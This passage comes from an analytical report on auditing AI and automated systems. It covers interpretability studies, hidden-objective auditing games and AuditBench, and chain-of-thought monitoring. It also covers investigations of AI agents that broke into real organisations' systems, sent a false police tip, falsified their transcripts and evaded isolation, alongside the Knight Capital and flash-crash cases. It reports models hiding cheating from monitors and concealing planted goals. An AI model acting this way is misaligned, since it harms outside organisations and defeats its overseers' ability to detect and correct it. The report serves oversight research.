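Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and found that look-ahead was working normally. The winning moves usually involved a sacrifice, and the network tended to replace them with quiet, safe moves. When the researchers weakened its preference for reducing the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

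The training objective did not cause these errors. When the researchers recreated the search that generates Leela's training data, it chose the winning move in 99% of the forgotten puzzles. Someone who knew the training objective and had correctly identified the look-ahead would still have mispredicted the network's move. The full engine can recover many of the winning moves by searching longer, but a company might deploy a network without that backup. The detailed experiments covered one network, and the researchers did not work out exactly how the preference for safety overrides the look-ahead.

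Even if the bank's auditor finds a working check on trade size in the network, the auditor still has to test whether some other preference can override it, using cases where the two conflict.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes can find human concepts in a network, but an optimiser may also use concepts that people don't have. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for such concepts and tested whether people could learn them.

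They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. For each position, they looked for a direction v in the network's activations that satisfied

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ are the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ those along a rejected one. Among the directions that met this condition, they chose the one with the smallest total of absolute weights, which favours simple concepts. They then kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, and if AlphaZero's games expressed it better than human games did. The test on the weaker version removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the comparison with human games removed 27.1% of the rest. Fewer than 2 in 100 survived.

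Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before studying and 47% afterwards. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because the sample is tiny and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied ordinary AlphaZero puzzles would have helped rule this out.

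Even so, the experiment suggests that experts can learn something from a network's activations that nobody had put into words. In one puzzle, AlphaZero provokes a harmless-looking pawn move because that move makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. The researchers could describe examples like this, but were not sure what the puzzles for a single concept had in common. An auditor would need more than that to write a report. An auditor also can't discard 98% of the candidates, because a weaker model may be unable to learn the concept that explains a harmful decision.

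### Searching for a hidden objective

A hidden objective is a goal that shapes a system's behaviour but which the system doesn't disclose. Researchers can test whether auditors are able to detect one by planting it in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to look for it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test of this kind, called an auditing game, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the automated graders that companies use in training. For example, the model put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong because it had learned that graders scored recipes with chocolate more highly. They also trained it not to reveal this goal.

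Four teams investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth could only query the model through an API, and it failed. This is good evidence that deeper access can help, but it involves only one model and four teams. It also doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams could search the training data for clues.

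Later in 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues made the game repeatable by having AI agents investigate the same model in place of human teams. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to a much wider range of models. It used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to admit the behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method.

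The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most tests it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each test, and the researchers counted the test as a success if any guess was right. They ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

| What the agent could use besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
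| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. In each, a helper model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results. Having a model write the user's side of a conversation works because it may reproduce the kind of user from its training. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When the agent had this model write the user's side, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of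 16 runs. No interpretability tool helped the agent identify this behaviour.

The five tools that used the models' internals included sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and two ways of changing activations. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against admissions. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations with the same milder training. On models with the stronger training, the agent did 3 to 4 percentage points worse with these tools than without them. Across all 56 models, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

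Interpretability tools clearly helped in some cases, despite these averages. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs. It found it in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, and in 14 with an activation oracle. Two of the tools that didn't need access to the model's internals did slightly better, with 15 successful runs each.

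### Why a good tool may not help the investigator

Tools that revealed useful evidence on their own often failed to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool. For example, in two-thirds of the runs where the agent could have the model continue raw text, it never tried.

Other tools distracted the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of these runs it used its questions to test ideas from Petri. It detected excessive agreement with users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but detected a strong concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. Models that the researchers had altered to be more honest often reported faults they didn't have, which led the agent to follow false leads.

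The agent also failed to draw conclusions from good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

A human expert or a stronger agent might do better, so these figures aren't an upper limit on what the tools can achieve. But anyone relying on a tool in an audit should test it with the person or agent who will use it. It isn't enough for a developer to show that the right feature appears somewhere in the output, especially when the output is too long to read.

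The planted behaviours are also simpler than the objectives an auditor worries about most. A habit of flattery appears in ordinary conversation, so the agent in AuditBench can find it by chatting with the model. Both the agent and the human teams inferred objectives from some mixture of answers, features and training data, rather than reading them directly from a network's weights.

### Reading what a model writes before it answers

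Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it takes much less work than analysing activations, and auditors can do it without access to the weights if the company provides the full text. Another model can read the reasoning and flag suspicious passages for people to check.

A model's written reasoning can be informative because the model often needs it to work out an answer. To multiply two long numbers, for example, it may have to write down intermediate results and use them in later steps. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor caught much more cheating on programming tasks when it could read a model's reasoning as well as its actions. Sometimes the model had written that it planned to cheat.

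A model can reach an answer for one reason and write down another. Miles Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 by showing models example questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern. In a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a planted hint in only about 25% of the cases where it had used one. These models are now old, but an auditor can run the same kind of test on a new one.

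An auditor can also edit a model's reasoning and see whether the answer changes, as Fish and colleagues did with their pricing models. If the answer stays the same whatever the reasoning contains, the reasoning probably did not produce it.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less useful. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) warns more generally that a system trained to satisfy its monitor may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

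In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had declined in its GPT-6 Astra model. Monitorability is how well a reader of a model's reasoning can detect the behaviour they are looking for. A monitor that worked on one model may therefore work less well on its successor, so auditors should measure the monitor's detection rate again for each new version.

### Whether a partial reading is enough

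All these methods give only a partial view of a network, and critics can object that this is not enough for an audit. Researchers can confirm that a mechanism exists by changing it and observing the effect, but this doesn't rule out other mechanisms. The bank's auditor might find a feature that represents the $1 million limit and show that strengthening it makes the network trade less. The network could still contain another mechanism that ignores the limit for certain clients. The auditor could miss it because it never operates during the tests, or because it lies in the part of the activations that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

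Interpretability can't currently support an auditor's claim that a network has no hidden objective. The 21 unexplained channels in the Sokoban network could contain something important, and a large language model has far more room for hidden mechanisms.

Audits rarely depend on complete knowledge. Financial auditors, for example, offer only reasonable assurance. Shah and colleagues likewise treat interpretability as a way to strengthen other safeguards, such as monitoring and limits on a system's access, which would still be in place if interpretability missed a problem. On this view, an auditor needs evidence that is more likely to appear if the network has a hidden objective than if it doesn't.

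How much that evidence is worth depends on how often the auditor detects a hidden objective and how often they raise a false alarm. Let p be the share of similar models that have a hidden objective, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden objective is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose that 10% of models have one and that auditors raise a false alarm for 5% of the rest.

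| Detection rate | Chance of a hidden objective if the auditor finds nothing | Chance if the auditor reports one |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 8.4% | 33% |
| 58% | 4.7% | 56% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% |

In AuditBench, the tools' average success rate was 22% on the hardest group of models, and the best tool's rate across all models was 58%. A clean report from a tool with a 22% success rate hardly changes the starting estimate of 10%. If the rate were 90%, a clean report would be strong evidence, even if much of the network remained unexplained.

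AuditBench can't measure the false-alarm rate, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses. A better test would include normal models, let the agent report that it found nothing, and cover more behaviours. Running the agent repeatedly on the same 14 behaviours gives a precise success rate for those, but the rate for new ones could easily differ by 10 or 20 percentage points.

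Researchers could test whether interpretability justifies the access it requires. They could let the same investigators only query a model at first, then give them the weights, the training data or both, and compare their detection and false-alarm rates. If adding the weights to queries and training data didn't improve the results, companies would have a good reason to keep the weights private.

The results would still come from objectives that researchers had planted. Sheshadri and colleagues note that planting an objective through narrow training changes a small, readable part of a network, which may make the behaviour easier to find than behaviour that emerges in ordinary training. Detection rates from planted objectives are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

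## Inspection after the fact and limits set in advance

An auditor who can't rule out a hidden objective before a company deploys a system can still examine what the system did. After-the-fact inspection means examining records once a decision has taken effect to find out what happened, why, and who is responsible. Tax inspectors and accident investigators work this way, without having to follow decisions as people make them.

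This kind of inspection can replace a review of the decision path only if four conditions hold:

1. Someone notices the harm.
2. The record of what happened is complete and true.
3. Investigators can reconstruct the cause.
4. Someone can reverse the harm or pay for it.

### Noticing the harm

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down about 4% that day fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast.

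A more recent case took longer to understand. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software when about 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to discover that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

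The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic was able to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. A random sample of 500 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including any of the six. Anthropic found them because it knew to look for a model reaching the internet from a test that should have been sealed off.

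Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that transcript reviews also found that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The model had been told to perform example tasks on random web pages. The tip was marked as spam, and the police confirmed the incident after Anthropic told them about it.

Anthropic at least had transcripts to search and a clear idea of what counted as a fault. A borrower wrongly refused a loan or a shopper charged 2% too much sees nothing unusual. LawAI, a legal research group, argues that AI companies should have to report serious incidents because they may be reluctant to disclose them. That requirement would not have revealed the Claude incidents any sooner, since Anthropic didn't know about them until July.

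### Testing whether the record is complete

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually frank about how the investigators worked.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned on two, but they found gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, OpenAI added a broader set of 1,196 transcripts from agents that had communicated with one another although they were meant to be isolated. The investigators had already seen some of these transcripts. They also received more than 70,000 messages and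 files that the agents had exchanged, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

To find out how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the step at which an agent had written each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents that wrote well over 95% of the messages. But most transcripts had small gaps, so they estimate that they saw a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Any auditor who has two separate records of the same events can use this test. A bank's auditor, for example, could pick payments from customers' statements and look for them in the log of the system that approved them.

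The agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Every case METR found was small and easy to spot, but METR can't rule out better-hidden ones. A company can make falsification harder by keeping its logs on a separate system that the AI can't alter. It can also send an outsider a fingerprint of each day's log, so that any later change would be detectable.

Even an accurate record may be too long to read. METR says most of the transcripts are very long, often many millions of tokens. If they averaged only two million tokens, one person reading at 250 words a minute would need about 130,000 hours to read them all, or more than 60 working years. The investigators therefore had AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. METR took no other payment.

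The AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only some of it. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and one described an act without making clear that it was malicious or deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, so the investigation had the problem of AI reviewers sharing blind spots with the system they review. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but is not confident that it would have detected them.

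The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have done the work by hand in the time available. Their account of the main events is fairly well supported, because it rests on messages and transcripts they could compare. Their finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is weaker, because it depends on AI agents having searched thoroughly and reported honestly.

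### From a log to a cause

A log doesn't record what would have happened under different conditions, which is part of any claim about cause. For example, if impossible tasks caused the agents to attack Hugging Face, they would have left it alone had all their tasks been possible. OpenAI was running a test whose developers estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. METR found that agents with impossible tasks were usually the ones that started looking for ways to cheat. To establish that the impossible tasks caused the attack, someone would have to run the same agents on possible tasks and compare the results.

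Investigators can test such claims by replaying a decision, which means running the system again under the same conditions and then changing one of them. To do so, they need:

- the same version of the system, including its weights and settings
- the contents of its memory at the start
- everything it received from outside, such as prompts, prices, web pages and messages, in the original order
- the random numbers it used, because language models choose their words partly at random
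- hardware and software that carry out the arithmetic in the same order

If the random numbers are lost, investigators can still repeat the run many times. Suppose agents break the rules in 30 of 100 runs with an impossible task and in 3 of 100 runs with a possible one. The impossible task clearly makes rule-breaking more likely, although nobody can say whether a particular agent would have behaved well if its task had been possible.

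METR's investigators could not do any of this with the main model, which powered about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. A replay would have been difficult even with the model, because hundreds of agents were reacting to each other's messages.

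The investigators could report the reasons agents wrote down. The attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the test was scored, and many agents acknowledged that it was outside their task. But a model's written reasoning may differ from what produced its behaviour, and the agreed questions did not cover how training led to that behaviour. METR has proposed fuller investigations, in which outsiders could run the models, interview staff and search the training data. The Decoder reports that METR expects these to take weeks or months.

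OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. The investigators admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their decisions about the text, but they stand by their findings. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams object that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body with the power to demand documents and testimony.

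Officials who investigated the flash crash had such powers and still found the cause hard to establish. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate different parts of the US markets, published a preliminary report twelve days after the crash (Schapiro and Gensler, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*, 2010). The final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), was not published until 30 September, almost five months after the crash.

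Much of the attention after the flash crash of May 6, 2010 went to a mutual fund company that had used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, in an already nervous market. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner at the time, wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". In WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, an analyst said there had been no market manipulation.

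In April 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, with manipulating the same futures market, including on the day of the crash. He had placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel, which made it look as though more people wanted to sell than really did. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

An order a trader cancels never becomes a trade, so investigators who look only at completed trades will miss it. In 2010, US regulators also had no single record of orders and trades across all the markets. A researcher quoted in The Trade's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun* thought such a record might have cut the inquiry from five months to a few weeks, but doubted that the time saved was worth $4 billion. The record would not have settled how much Sarao's orders contributed to the crash,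 because nobody can rerun the afternoon without them and see what the other traders do.

### Reversing the harm

After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled only trades at prices more than 60% away from those just before the fall, so an investor who had sold shares at half their earlier price got nothing back. The exchanges chose this cut-off after the event, and in September 2010 they began testing clearer rules for cancelling trades.

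Exchanges can cancel a trade because they know both parties and can act before the money and shares change hands. Other harms are harder to undo. In the most serious of the Claude incidents, the model obtained passwords or similar credentials and access to several hundred rows of an organisation's data. The organisation can replace the credentials, but it can't make the data secret again. If a bank wrongly refuses a family a mortgage, someone else may buy the house before the bank corrects its mistake.

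In such cases, the company responsible can still pay compensation or a fine. It might also try to prevent the harm to avoid paying, in which case a regulator who inspects a few decisions influences all the others.

### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty deters misconduct only if the expected penalty is greater than the gain. If q is the chance of detection, F the penalty and G the gain, the condition is

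q × F > G

Suppose the payments company from the sampling example gains $100 each time it handles a payment dishonestly, and an inspector reviews 500 of its 10 million decisions a day. The chance that the inspector sees a particular decision is 1 in 20,000, so the fine for each dishonest decision caught must exceed $2 million to make dishonesty unprofitable. If inspectors recognise only half of the dishonest decisions they see, the fine must exceed $4 million. Courts are unlikely to impose fines this large for a gain of $100.

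The regulator does much better if finding one dishonest payment leads to a search for the rest. Say the company handles 1% of its payments dishonestly, or 100,000 a day. The inspector has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one in a single day's sample. If the regulator can then use the log to identify all the others, a penalty of just over $100 per dishonest payment removes the expected gain. Inspection after the fact can therefore deter systematic cheating, but it does little to deter an occasional dishonest decision that resembles no other.

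The calculation also assumes that the company can pay. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this weakness of liability in the 1980s. A company that can lose no more than it owns has too little reason to prevent larger harms. Suppose a company with assets of $50 million has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage, and could remove the risk for $2 million a year. The expected damage is $10 million a year, so the precaution is worth its cost. But the company would expect to pay only 1% of $50 million, or $500,000 a year, and would save money by doing nothing.

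Shavell concluded that safety rules that apply before harm occurs have an advantage over liability when companies can't pay for the damage or are likely to avoid being sued. Compulsory insurance can also help, especially if the insurer can check a company's precautions and charge more when they are poor. An insurer that can't assess an opaque optimiser may instead ask for a limit on what the system can do.

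### Limits that require no understanding of the system

Companies and regulators can set limits that apply whichever path led to a decision:

- An order limit rejects any single order above a certain size, or at a price too far from the current one.
- A loss or position limit stops a system from trading once its losses or holdings reach a set amount.
- A trading halt pauses the whole market in a share when its price moves too quickly.
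- Delayed execution holds a decision for a fixed time, during which someone can cancel it.
- Reversible execution lets someone undo a decision after it has taken effect.

The people who enforce these limits don't need to know the system's objective or whether it searches through options. The most they can lose is given by a simple bound:

loss ≤ maximum rate of loss × (time to detect + time to stop)

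Suppose a program can place at most five orders a second to buy shares, each order for no more than $10,000. Even if every share turned out to be worthless, the program could lose at most $50,000 a second. If staff need 40 seconds to notice a problem and 20 seconds to switch the program off, the loss can't exceed $3 million. A limit on total purchases would cap the loss at $500,000 if set at that amount, however slowly the staff reacted.

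The bound is only as reliable as the figure for the maximum rate. A cap on the value of each order limits the loss when a program buys shares, but not when it sells borrowed shares, because the program must later buy them back and their price could rise without limit. The company would need a separate limit on borrowed shares and would have to assume a highest price for buying them back.

A delay reduces the loss further. If the company can cancel every decision for a time D after the system makes it, only decisions older than D can do harm before the system stops:

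loss ≤ maximum rate of loss × (time to detect + time to stop − D)

If the delay before an action takes effect is longer than the time reviewers need to detect a fault and stop the action, they can prevent any loss. A bank that holds large transfers for an hour and can identify a fault within 40 minutes has at least 20 minutes to cancel all of the faulty ones.

During the flash crash, a five-second trading halt seems to have helped. At 2:45 p.m., an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the falling futures contracts. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover. The exchange hadn't yet worked out who was selling or why, and officials later spent almost five months on that question.

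### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs how the loss happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used a program to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July it installed new code on the program's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them. That server still had code Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had separated this old code from the function that counted the shares already traded, and had not tested the code again. When the market opened on 1 August, the server kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 small customer orders.

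The SEC could identify the cause because Knight's program, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, followed instructions that people had written. But Knight's staff didn't know the cause at the time, and they left the program connected to the market while they looked for it. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. The old code then started running on those servers too, and the losses grew faster.

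Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. At that rate, an automatic stop after 10 seconds would have limited the loss to about $1.7 million. The actual loss did not build up evenly, because much of it depended on the prices at which Knight later sold the shares, but a stop would have left it with far fewer shares to sell.

Knight had a limit that could have triggered such a stop. The unexplained trades went into an account with a $2 million position limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block orders. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If these grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. Senior staff saw large positions building as soon as the market opened, but the monitoring screen didn't show the limits, gave no warnings, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

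Before the market opened, when no harm had yet occurred, Knight's computers sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning an error in the program. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts and staff did not usually read them. The SEC also notes that Knight had no control to compare the orders leaving the program with those entering it. Even someone who knew nothing about the code could have seen from that comparison that millions of orders were far too many for 212 customer orders.

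Knight paid a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013), less than 3% of what it had already lost. A larger fine would probably not have prevented the accident, because Knight stood to bear any trading loss itself and still hadn't foreseen the danger. The previous October, it had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake. Knight fixed that problem but didn't ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

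### Rules for automated trading

The SEC fined Knight under the market access rule, which it adopted in November 2010. The rule requires brokers and dealers with direct access to US exchanges to have controls designed to block orders that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also block orders that are clearly wrong in price or size, or that look like duplicates. Each firm must describe its controls in writing and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

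The rule doesn't require a trading strategy to be sensible, or a firm to explain why its program placed an order. But a firm can too easily conclude that it complies. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that its controls met the rule after an assessment that mostly listed the controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They didn't consider what would happen if the order-splitting program failed. An auditor should therefore read the document that describes a limit and also try to exceed the limit under safe conditions.

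The European Union's rules go further. They have applied since January 2018 as part of MiFID II, a law on financial markets. Firms that trade by algorithm must test their programs before using them and set limits on the price, value and number of orders. They must monitor trading as it happens, with alerts within five seconds of a problem, and have a "kill" function that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Exchanges must be able to halt trading when prices move sharply.

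The European rules also require a firm's compliance staff to understand, at least in general terms, how its algorithms work, and regulators can ask for a description of its strategies. High-frequency traders must record all their orders in time sequence, including cancelled ones. These records give investigators evidence that a list of completed trades lacks, but the limits provide the immediate protection.

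US regulators responded to the flash crash with trading halts for individual stocks. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 stock whose price had moved by 10% within the previous five minutes. Halts like these don't replace a firm's own limits. During Knight's accident, its trades contributed to price changes of between 5% and 10% in 38 stocks, too little to trigger a 10% halt.

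A similar idea appears in a bill that Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, introduced with a Republican colleague. According to Lieu's office, it would require companies that develop the most advanced models to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down in an emergency. That would let a company stop a model faster, but the company would still have to detect the emergency.

### What limits cost, and how they fail

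A limit also stops some good decisions. Suppose a trading firm's automatic stop goes off by mistake once a month, costing $50,000 in lost business each time, or $600,000 a year. If the stop removes a 1 in 500 yearly chance of losing $460 million, it saves $920,000 a year on average and is worth having. If it went off by mistake every week, it would cost $2.6 million a year, and the firm might prefer a looser limit. The 1 in 500 is a guess, however, and a firm that has never had such an accident can easily guess too low. Managers also see the interruptions every month, so they are likely to feel pressure to relax the limit.

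Limits that are sensible for each firm can also cause harm when many firms apply them at once. When prices fell sharply on 6 May 2010, many firms' trading programs paused automatically. The pauses protected each firm, but buyers disappeared, and some shares briefly traded for a cent. Regulators can reduce this risk by halting all trading in a share, so that buyers and sellers stop at the same time.

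Delay can harm the people who are waiting. A bank that holds every unusual payment for a day will stop some fraud, but it will also leave honest customers unable to pay a hotel or a hospital. The bank could hold only large payments to new recipients, but an optimiser rewarded for completing payments might then learn to split them into smaller ones, like the earlier trading system that avoids review. Limiting the total paid to one recipient in a week would make this harder.

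The limit also has to actually be in place. In the Claude incidents, Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the test environment, and neither company knew. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner. OpenAI's agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another. An AI agent that can look for ways around a restriction is harder to constrain than Knight's order-splitting program, so auditors should test the restriction itself by trying to get around it.

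### Harms that stay within every limit

A limit on money or orders does not stop a single cheap action with serious consequences. The false homicide tip cost nothing to send and required only one web form. It did little harm because it was marked as spam, but a more convincing tip could have led the police to an innocent person. A company can block an agent from submitting any forms, but the agent then can't do any useful task that requires one.

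Slow harms are a bigger gap in limits set in advance. Suppose the payments company's system overcharges customers by five cents on each of its 10 million payments a day. A five-cent error would not trigger an order limit or trading halt, and few customers would complain. Customers would lose only $500,000 a day, but the error could go undetected for years. After three years, they would have lost almost $550 million, more than Knight lost in 45 minutes.

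After-the-fact inspection has the same weakness here, because nobody notices the harm and so nobody opens the log, even if the company's records are perfect and it could easily repay everyone. Someone would have to check for the overcharging by recalculating a random sample of charges from the published prices. A regulator looking for discrimination in lending would need the comparisons between groups described earlier.

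## What regulators, companies and outside assessors now do

Regulators expect some companies to test their models, keep logs or hire independent reviewers, and AI developers have begun to let outsiders work in their offices. Almost none of these arrangements require anyone to follow every decision path. They differ mainly in who does the checking and what happens to a company that checks badly.

### Model risk in banks

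In April 2026, the three main US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates, such as a borrower's chance of default. The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

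They want these banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", in which experts criticise a model and get it changed where necessary. The experts need to understand the model, be independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the bank to force a change. An analyst who finds a serious flaw in a credit model but has no power to delay its launch does not provide effective challenge.

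Much of this work takes place in validation, which normally happens before a bank first uses a model. Validators examine the model's design, assumptions and data. For some models, the regulators accept that using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others may be more practical than assessing the underlying theory. Validators also compare the model's predictions with what happened, and the bank keeps monitoring the model as customers and markets change.

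Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year. If borrowers default independently, the bank should see between about 170 and 230 defaults in 95% of years. If it sees 260, either the model has become less accurate or something such as a recession has hit many borrowers at once, and the validators have to find out which. They can do this without retracing how the model scored any one borrower.

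The regulators say that the guidance is not enforceable and that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unlawful or unsafe practices. SR 11-7 advised banks to review each model at least once a year. Under SR 26-2, the frequency depends on the model's purpose, its method and how often it changes.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance covers a credit model made of boosted trees, but not an AI agent that reads applications, contacts employers and recommends a decision. The regulators say a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for the excluded tools, so banks get the least advice on the systems that are hardest to check. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three regulators, announced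 plans for a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". That request would only gather comments, so new guidance would take longer.

The definition also leaves out rule-based software with no statistical or economic theory behind it. Knight Capital's order-splitting program, for example, would probably not have counted as a model if a bank had run it.

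The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, defines models more broadly in SS1/23, a set of principles that took effect in May 2024. The principles apply to banks that are allowed to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The definition includes models with qualitative output, so a language model that writes credit assessments could count as one. The PRA also asks banks to consider similar controls for rule-based programs that strongly affect business decisions. It expects each bank to rank its models by importance and complexity, have them validated independently, and make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework. The PRA doesn't assure banks that they can depart from the principles without criticism.

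### European duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that supply or use high-risk AI systems. High-risk uses include hiring and judging whether a person is creditworthy. Ordinary retail pricing, route planning and share trading are not classed as high-risk, so many economically important systems fall outside these duties.

The duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, data protection law gives a refused applicant a right to an explanation.

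A supplier must build a high-risk system to record events automatically, and both the supplier and the deployer must keep the logs they control for at least six months. If a borrower defaulted in the fourth year of a five-year loan, a lender that kept logs for only six months would have deleted the relevant log long before. Financial law may require banks to keep such records longer.

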